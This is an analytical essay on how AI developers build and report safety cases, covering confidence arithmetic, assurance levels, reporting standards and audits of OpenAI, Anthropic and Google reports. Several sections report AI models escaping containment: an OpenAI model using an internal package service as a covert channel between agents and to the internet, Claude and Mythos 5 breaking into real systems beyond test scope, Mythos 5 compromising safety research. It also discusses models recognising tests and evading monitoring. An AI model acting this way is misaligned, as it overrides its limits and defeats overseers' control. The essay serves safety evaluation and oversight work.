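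To fix its argument, the coding company could extend the snapshots to live databases and practise restoring those too. It could instead use the operating system to block the agent's access to them, but customers who need that access would lose a feature. It could also replay tasks in the complete product and count only the losses that remain after restoring. About 3,000 tasks without such a loss would support the 0.1% limit directly, if the tasks are independent and resemble customers' work. Reynolds calls this approach replacement, because the new study makes the chain unnecessary for that claim. Replacement is usually better when a company can afford the study, but a developer can't test a catastrophe this way and has to rely on a chain.

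### How confidence combines

Suppose the repaired case has three necessary subclaims: one about the agent's damage rate, one about the share of losses that the snapshots restore, and one about how quickly monitoring detects a rise. The company supports each at 95% confidence, using methods that each have at most a 5% chance of giving a wrong limit. The chance that at least one of the three limits is wrong could then be as high as 15%, so if the company knows nothing about how the errors are related, it can guarantee only

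$$1 - (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85$$

or 85% confidence in all three together. If the errors were independent, the figure would be $0.95^3$, or 85.7%. It would reach 95% only if the errors always occurred together.

The guarantee falls to 50% with ten subclaims and to zero with twenty. To guarantee 95% for three, the company needs about 98.3% confidence in each. For a limit of 0.1%, that raises the number of clean tasks needed from 2,995 to about 4,100. These calculations cover only sampling error, so a defeater nobody thought of could make the real confidence much lower.

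Dependence matters far more when protections back each other up. If three filters each miss 10% of destructive commands, and their mistakes are independent, one command in 1,000 gets past all of them. If all three miss the same commands, one in ten gets through.

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models broke out of containment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company had separated the agents from each other and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the model used an internal service for software packages as a message board between the agents, then reached the internet through the same service. A safety case that counted the two separations as independent protections would have overestimated both.

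In September, a faulty network setting let an agent in training send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A subclaim that monitoring detects escapes quickly would have been true, but the safety case would also have needed a subclaim about how quickly staff can act. OpenAI has since added a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

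### What OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

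OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and the company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, though OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough.

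Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, its policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model weights. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it unilaterally. Its own commitments include publishing Risk Reports that explain how it weighs the risks.

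The standard replaced a system of fixed AI Safety Levels in February 2026. It gives developers flexibility when nobody can specify the right tests in advance, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

The claim that needs a strong argument can also change. In the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, it was whether a model could replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier, and the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Showing that a model is below one threshold may not show that it is below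 the other, so a safety case should quote the version it uses.

### Confirmation and the search for defeaters

Engineers in other industries have long complained that people who write safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to confirm it. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They also cite the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

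Feakins and colleagues think much of this criticism applies to the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Aircraft engineers reduce hazards throughout the design instead of relying only on test flights. Many AI safety cases cover mainly the decision to deploy a finished model, when the developer has already spent heavily on it and has a strong reason to want it approved. If the coding company had started its case during design, it might have asked earlier whether the agent needed access to live databases.

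An author who starts earlier still has an interest in the conclusion. The usual remedy is to give the evidence to reviewers with no stake in the release and have them search for defeaters. A reviewer of the coding company's case could ask for the replay's incidents sorted by type of data, which would expose the problem with the snapshots. The reviewer could also plant losses that customers wouldn't notice for months, or let the agent try to delete the snapshots. Such reviews can do more than confirm the author's view. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found only weak support for its broader claims.

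Outside assessors are also starting to get closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest. Anthropic plans to have at least one "disinterested external party" review its Risk Reports once its models can automate research. But if each assessor tests only one safeguard, they could all do good work and still miss a gap between two safeguards. At least one reviewer needs to see the whole argument and have permission to challenge its top claim.

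The value of a failed search for defeaters, like that of a failed capability test, depends on how hard the reviewers looked. The coding company should therefore publish what its reviewers could see, how long they had and what they tried. It should also list any defeaters the reviewers raised that it couldn't rule out, even if it decides to release the agent.

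## What a shared vocabulary for claims would need

Suppose two companies each report that their coding agent is "aligned". The first asked its model 500 written questions, such as how to free up disk space, and the model nearly always suggested a safe command. The second searched six months of customers' logs and found very few destructive actions. Both reports could be accurate, but a buyer who saw only the word "aligned" couldn't tell that the second company knows far more about how often customers lose files.

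Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' levels of evidence, the first company has made a response-level claim and the second a deployment-level claim. The researchers recommend replacing "model M is aligned" with a statement of how the model scores on named dimensions, with a given scaffold in a given context.

Even people who propose clearer terms use the same words differently. Lee and colleagues call a claim "marginal" if it compares a system's safety with that of an earlier version or another baseline. The TRACE paper uses "marginal" for a score averaged over test-like and deployment-like conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues introduced "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and learned only after writing most of the paper that someone had already used the term with a very different meaning.

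### What authors would have to agree on

A claim needs one label for its logical form and another for its level of evidence. For example, the coding company's promise about 0.1% of customers' tasks is a threshold claim at the deployment level. The existing lists of forms don't match. TRACE has terms for existence, bound, prevalence and threshold claims but not for comparisons with an earlier version, which Lee and colleagues do name. NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 and the EU's glossary may settle some of the terms.

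Authors also need a fixed way to describe the tested system, because Ristea and Mavroudis found that a model's name may not always refer to the same configuration. A firmware auditor can record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Customers of a hosted AI model usually have nothing equivalent, so a report has to list the version, prompt, tools, settings and test dates.

A shared vocabulary could specify how much evidence each phrase requires. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) ranks scientific claims this way. An author whose idea merely fits the literature may write that AI "proposed a possible mechanism". To write that a finding can support a drug, the author needs evidence of safety and efficacy, and external validation. A safety report could similarly reserve "did not occur in the test" for a clean test result, and "occurs in at most 0.1% of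 customers' tasks" for results from a large enough representative sample.

A claim that nobody has settled needs a status too, and there are several ways for a claim to be unsettled.

| Status | Meaning | Example for the 0.1% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence meets the standard the author set beforehand | 3,000 clean, independent tasks that resemble customers' work |
| Refuted | The evidence counts against the claim by the same standard | A replay whose whole interval is above 0.1% |
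| Unresolved | A suitable test left both possibilities open | 200 clean tasks |
| Undetermined | Nobody could run a suitable test, for a stated reason | A new product with no customers' sessions to replay |
| Not assessed | Nobody has tried | The same claim about beginners |

Vishwarupe and colleagues use "undetermined" in TRACE both for replays that nobody can build and for results too noisy to interpret. Separate words would help more, because extra runs can fix only the noise. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI-generated answers, makes another useful distinction, between evidence that an evaluator can't assess and a claim with no evidence. In a safety report, the first might be a set of confidential logs and the second a claim that the company made up.

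Each claim should also point to its evidence. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a system for AI-assisted research, keeps a ledger that records each claim's identifier, required evidence and current status. Until a claim has the required evidence, an author may present it only as something weaker, such as a hypothesis or a plan. This is mainly to stop authors from broadening a claim as they write. For instance, the fact that the system records a hash of every file doesn't establish that hashes make research easier to reproduce.

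Finally, the entry needs expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. They suggest checking each element about as often as it changes: a company's governance once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and an API's behaviour continuously.

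### Four proposals, field by field

Several reporting forms already exist, STREAM among them. The four below start from different places, so each records things that the others leave out.

The alignment profile is a six-row form from the same paper as the four levels of evidence. Whoever completes it states the level of the claim, the model's training and scores, which aspects of interaction were tested, the scaffold, the context, and which configurations the evidence covers. The form is short enough to print in any paper, and "not measured" is an acceptable entry. But it has no row for a threshold or an expiry date, so the coding company could complete it without committing to any rate of destructive actions.

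TRACE's restricted claim report is closer to what the company needs. In it, the auditor records the original and restricted claims, the scoring rule, the model version, the date of access, any excluded cases and the share of the original test that the replay covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim registry to go with it, in which every claim in a system card would have an identifier linked to its evidence and status. A later auditor could then change one claim's status without rewriting the report. They hope AI safety institutes in several countries will eventually maintain such a registry together.

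In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use software to collect published scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors. The software traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a single benchmark, a subset of its questions, and a scoring rule. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Another company could correctly report a different "MATH" score for the same model.

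Each card shows whether a reader could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other reports. It doesn't give grades or pass marks. In June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, which makes it the only one of the four proposals in operation at scale. (Confusingly, Jo and Wilson also propose an "Evaluation Card". Theirs is a set of four questions about what a higher score means and which assumptions that meaning depends on.)

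Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results. Where both developers and outsiders had reported on a pair, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

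The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards call for. That figure probably understates how much benchmark designers write down, because the tool takes much of its documentation from a separate set of descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

The forerunner of these proposals, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024), came from a team led by Microsoft researchers. It expresses every measurement as an amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the coding agent, this would be the rate (amount) of destructive actions without permission (concept) in tasks (instances) from professional programmers' work (population). The evaluator has to define all four, then decide how to measure or sample them.

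The form exposes mismatches, such as a claim about ordinary use whose instances come from testers trying to provoke the harm. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their standard gives no guidance on how to interpret a measurement or which decisions the measurement should inform. The standard can therefore define the 0.4% from the replay but doesn't address the 0.1% limit.

| | Alignment profile | TRACE report and registry | Evaluation Cards | Microsoft-led standard |
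|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A claim of alignment | A safety claim | A published score | A measurement task |
| Form of claim | Not recorded | Existence, bound, prevalence or threshold | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Level of evidence | Model, response, interaction or deployment | Test-like and deployment-like conditions | Not recorded | Part of the population |
| Tested system | Model, scaffold and context | Version, settings, tools and access date | Model name and some settings | Part of the population |
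| Threshold | None | Set before the audit | None for claims | None |
| Gaps | "Not measured" | "Undetermined", with a reason | A list of missing fields | No status |
| Expiry | None | Tied to the version tested | A field for outdated models and benchmarks, so far empty | None |
| Use shown by its authors | A suggested template | Three published cases, with no new measurements | A live public tool | An invented search engine |

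None of the four forms requires the author to write out the warrant for a deployment claim, which is the reason the evidence should hold for customers. TRACE comes closest because the auditor has to explain each restriction, but the auditor doesn't have to explain why a claim passes. A company could add the warrant to any of these forms in one sentence.

### How closely somebody checked

A reader may also want to know how much to trust the person who checked a claim. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for companies developing the most advanced AI.

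| Level | Length of audit | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety cases, staff interviews | Problems outside the auditors' sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
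| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, logs and major decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the highest level might be possible in late 2027 if investment began soon. They call the levels preliminary sketches, and the costs are very uncertain.

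A high assurance level doesn't mean that a product is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A record needs to include both the assurance level and the status of the claim, since an AAL-1 audit might find strong evidence for a narrow claim while an AAL-3 audit leaves a broader one unresolved.

For the coding company, an AAL-1 auditor would largely take the company's word that the replayed sessions were a fair sample. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that the tested version was the one customers were using. A small company might reasonably decide that it can't afford either audit, but it should then state that nobody outside the company has checked its claim.

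### Context of use

US drug and device regulation has a well-established way to tie evidence to a purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies a biomarker, such as a blood test or a scan measurement, for a stated "context of use". In 2016 it qualified total kidney volume for choosing patients for trials in polycystic kidney disease, because patients with larger kidneys tend to get worse faster. That qualification doesn't cover other uses of the measurement, such as treating slower kidney growth as proof that a drug works.

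When a medical device company relies on a computer simulation, the FDA asks it to state the simulation's context of use. The agency expects stronger evidence when a decision depends heavily on the simulation and a mistake could do serious harm.

AI safety reports could borrow the idea by naming the decision that each claim should inform. Test T might be good enough for choosing between two versions of the agent but not for promising customers a rate of 0.1%. The comparison is limited because the FDA judges whether the evidence is sufficient, while a developer that writes its own context of use can write one that its evidence already fits. An agent's behavior can also change when somebody edits its system prompt, a problem that scan measurements don't have.

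### The coding agent's record

Combining the most useful fields gives a record like this for the coding agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | When professional programmers use version 2.1 and give it access to their files, it takes a destructive action without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks |
| Form and level | Threshold claim, deployment level |
| Decision | Whether to release version 2.1 to these users |
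| Tested system | Version 2.1 with its standard prompt, tools and safeguards; settings and test dates in the linked logs |
| Test evidence | No destructive actions in 3,000 tasks on test T |
| Replay evidence | Destructive actions in 8 of 2,000 tasks rebuilt from customers' work: 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.17% to 0.79% |
| Status of the original claim | Refuted by the replay and withdrawn; "inverted" in TRACE's terms |
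| Restricted claim | Version 2.1 took no destructive actions without permission in 3,000 tasks on test T |
| Reason for the restriction | The rate in deployment-like conditions was above the limit |
| Not assessed | Beginners, altered settings, and which features of test T caused the difference |
| Assurance | Limited: an outside auditor ran the replay but took the company's word that its logs were complete |
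| Expiry | A printed date, or any change to the model, prompt, tools or safeguards |

The restricted claim is true, but a customer who saw only that claim might well reach the conclusion the replay refuted. The company should include the replay result whenever it quotes the claim.

Calling the claim "inverted" takes more evidence than calling it "refuted", because TRACE requires matching or equivalent tasks in both conditions. If the replayed tasks were harder than test T, the company would still have to withdraw its claim, but it couldn't attribute the whole gap to the agent behaving differently under test.

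If the company adds automatic snapshots, it changes the safeguards, so this record expires. The new version needs its own record, and the old record should stay public so customers can see why the product changed.

### Weaker claims, blank fields and missing claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "restricted-claim shopping" for a developer rewording claims until they pass. They propose showing both the original and the restricted claim, but concede that readers still have to notice the difference. This remedy also fails if the developer starts with a weak claim. If the coding company had promised only that its agent would do no damage on test T, the original and restricted claims would be identical.

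Registering the claim before testing would help. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for preregistered protocols and statements of what a result "does/does not imply". A company could still test privately before registering. An auditor is more likely to catch this with access to the company's earlier test logs than with the registration alone.

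The alignment profile also lets developers write "not measured" everywhere, on the assumption that a reviewer will notice when a paper makes a deployment claim without evidence above the response level. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the form as a way to encourage honesty, and don't claim that it can stop developers from strategically leaving entries blank.

Counting claims that have no evidence attached would lower the score of a report that leaves evidence out. Suppose a report makes ten important claims. Three are fully supported by their evidence, one has evidence that doesn't support it, and six have no evidence attached. The company could advertise that 75% of its assessable claims have full support. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* instead divides by all ten claims, which gives 30%. It allows the 75% figure only alongside the share of claims that anyone could assess, which is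 40%.

A company with good evidence for three of its ten claims could raise that share from 30% to 65% by adding ten trivial claims with good evidence. One defence is to mark how much depends on each claim. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) does this for its own argument. It labels a claim critical if the main thesis would collapse or need substantial narrowing without it, and it states what would falsify the most exposed claims. In a safety report, somebody other than the developer should check the labels, since a developer could label an awkward claim peripheral.

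A claim that is left out of the report is harder to catch. A registry shows which claims auditors have examined, so a reader can see, for example, that a company has ten entries on cybersecurity and none on lost data. But the reader has to know what to look for, and Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the registry only a partial solution. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope during an audit and require them to report what they left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

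These remedies rely on independent auditors, and a company may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and payment that doesn't depend on the findings. They doubt that these measures are enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor may still want to be hired again. They recommend finding another way to pay auditors, but don't settle on one.

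### The cost of filling in forms

Reuel and colleagues object to new forms because much of the information already exists in model cards and test logs, and copying it out again wastes evaluators' time. They note that developers have been slow to adopt this type of documentation. Their tool extracts what it can automatically and produces a card even when fields are missing. In its plain-language view, a missing setting appears as a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

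Automation works best for facts that software already records, such as the version, settings and scores. People still have to judge whether 0.1% is an acceptable limit and whether customers' work resembles test T. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may aim for good results on a standard form without reducing the risk.

Much of the effort goes into collecting the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the step from current system cards to a TRACE report small in the case of OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming work, because the researchers had already made most of the necessary measurements. But a replay in deployment-like conditions is still missing, and it may well take more effort than all the paperwork, which is a few hours of writing. A developer that skipped the replay could release an agent that does damage at four times the permitted rate.

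The coding company could limit the work by having software fill in the technical fields and writing a full record only for claims that could change its decision to release. The 0.1% claim needs a full record. A claim that the agent's menus are easy to read could have a single line, unless it covers the menu where customers approve deletions.

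## How well published safety reports support their claims

In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that AI companies didn't explain why their test results indicated safety. Two of the examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, one about biology and one about hacking, are worth following up because Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported on the same dangers in newer models.

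The biology example is Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 alongside the stronger Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and gave it extra safeguards. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without them because the model "remained below the thresholds of concern". The report mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 was safe.

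In the hacking example, OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient.

By September 2026, neither company was making these claims about its newest model, since each had concluded that the model had the dangerous ability. The companies now need to explain why their safeguards are enough. They still claim that their models cannot do more demanding tasks, such as designing novel weapons or automating AI research.

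### How many claims an outsider can check

Two audits have tried to measure how common the problem is, which a critic's examples can't show. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. Only 21% were directly verifiable on a six-field rubric. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the setting where the developer ran the test.

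Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that outsiders can directly verify would be about 13% to 33%. Even at the top of that range, outsiders couldn't directly verify two-thirds of the claims.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a large collection of tests.

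| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so these percentages may not apply to the system cards of the largest companies. They are also less precise than they look. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly what you would expect if the 412 claims were independent. But they came from only 92 documents, and an author who is careless about one claim in a card is probably careless about others. The low figure for safety claims is still worrying, because release decisions depend most on those claims.

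In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined fewer documents in more detail. They used STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, a checklist of 28 criteria that McCaslin helped write. The criteria include whether a report gives the number of questions, the exact model version, the uncertainty in the score, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The current version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks.

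The researchers applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most of the benchmarks, two of the three researchers separately compared the report with the checklist, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies, which could object.

Of the 23 criteria that the researchers summarised, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but no single benchmark met nearly that many. The best-documented benchmark in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation fully, and saying what result would have made the company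 abandon its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also complained about the last of these omissions.

Missing details can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. Those scores came from an easier version of the test, with one correct option per question. When the test's designers ran the harder version they recommend, in which a model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

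The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google had concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities in this area. That conclusion may have been right, since answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, but Google needed to make that argument in the report.

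These three companies were among the most open. Others had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare. But the reports came out before STREAM, and the study left out attacks by expert testers and trials with people, which may provide better evidence than benchmarks.

### Verifiable claims and true claims

None of these audits measures how many claims are false. If the coding company published all of test T, anyone could confirm that the agent did no damage in 3,000 tasks, but the company's promise to customers would still be wrong. The replay that refuted the promise used customers' private sessions, which the company couldn't publish, so the most informative evidence was the hardest for outsiders to check.

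Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains one claim that seems to have been true but inadequately supported, and another that Anthropic later corrected. The report covers all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and rates four catastrophic risks. It rates sabotage by AI models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty".

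The rating for automated research depends on an inability claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate the activities needed for R&D". Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate.

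The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. The company then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement.

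The warrant also had a gap, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress might speed up enormously. METR accepted the "very low" rating only because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that the model had automated a field of research.

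The rating for known weapons relied on safeguards, including safety classifiers. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

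Anthropic looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The strength of this evidence depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which Anthropic could estimate by planting some and checking how many it flags.

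Even a careful reader of the February report could not have found this gap. Repeating the classifier tests would not have revealed it either, because the classifiers could work perfectly where they were switched on and still be off elsewhere.

### How Anthropic changed its rating in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its misalignment section is a structured argument with eight numbered claims, which makes it much easier to examine than a list of scores. The section divides misalignment into kinds Anthropic knows about, unknown kinds pervasive enough for tests to reveal, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts.

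thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Each kind of misalignment contributes a probability, an expected harm, and a share of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. In symbols, the total risk is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the unprevented share. The formula is correct by definition, but thezvi doubts that it helps, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. Anthropic describes them with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which a reader can't multiply.

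| Anthropic's claim | Form | Main support | Limit or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | Inability, with a qualifier | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and of concealing their actions | Anthropic notes that these abilities may be stronger than it believes |
| "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | A probability with no number | Earlier models, training experiments, a review of the training process, and alignment tests | Anthropic notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes |
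| "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low" | Threshold with no number | Mostly Anthropic's experience | The context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it |
| "Threat modeling is sufficient" | Completeness | Eight specific pathways to catastrophe | The dangerous pathway may not be among the eight |

The last two objections are thezvi's. The table's second claim combines four arguments. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" on the basis of two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of the other two, but "very unlikely" overall. Weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine both the alignment tests and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic also acknowledges that several of its other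 claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities.

Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the February rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. According to The Next Web, the Mythos 5 review that Anthropic included in the report describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

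More uncertainty should raise a rating if the rating is an upper limit, but not necessarily if it is a best estimate, which can stay the same while the range around it widens. A company that wants to be cautious should probably report an upper limit, as the coding company does with its 0.1%. It isn't clear which of the two Anthropic's labels, such as "very low", are meant to be. According to thezvi, the total couldn't have been "very low" either way, because one of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

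The incidents are also evidence against the part of the August argument that relies on Anthropic's monitoring to detect dangerous behaviour before it causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected some of the company's hacking tests to the open internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In some of these tests, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic identified these cases only in a later search of about 141,000 transcripts, and its failure to notice them earlier should raise $u_i$.

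On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The Risk Report came out ten days later, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) didn't appear until 23 October. If a rating rests partly on recent incidents, the company should be open to revising it when it finishes studying them.

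In an April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already reported some of the underlying behaviour, "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", but argued that it did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions. The summer's incidents show that such actions can affect people outside the company, though they don't refute Anthropic's view, since none was a catastrophe.

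### Reading cards from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and gives the counts behind the comparison, so readers can trace much of the evidence. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, which would give a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% for the rate of serious flags if the tasks were independent. Outsiders can check that arithmetic and dispute the interpretation, but they can't rerun the simulation because it uses OpenAI's internal work.

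*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight earlier documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The better ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from the tested ability to the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. In its system card for o1, for instance, OpenAI warned that its dangerous-capability tests gave only a lower bound on risk, and that the final product might perform differently from the near-final model it had tested.

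Google's central claim about Gemini 3 Pro, made in late 2025, is that the model reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels. This is an inability claim, and readers need three documents to evaluate it. The short model card states the conclusion, a longer report defines the levels and explains the decision, and a methods supplement discloses that some scores for competitors' models came from the competitors rather than Google's own tests. Samadi finds that the documents together make a more serious case than the card alone, but this is little help to readers who have seen only the card, which is the document most likely to circulate.

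Meta's report on its Muse Spark model comes closer to what a claim about safeguards should include. It separates the risk before safeguards from the risk that remained afterwards. Meta thought the first was probably high for chemistry and biology, and considered the second acceptable in its Meta AI product. A critic can therefore dispute the safeguards without having to dispute the model's abilities.

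A card can also include the important evidence and still leave the wrong impression. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes this criticism of Anthropic's 2026 card. The card includes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious text that changes a model's instructions) and at handling risks of self-harm. Simula's researchers think the card gave these results too little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

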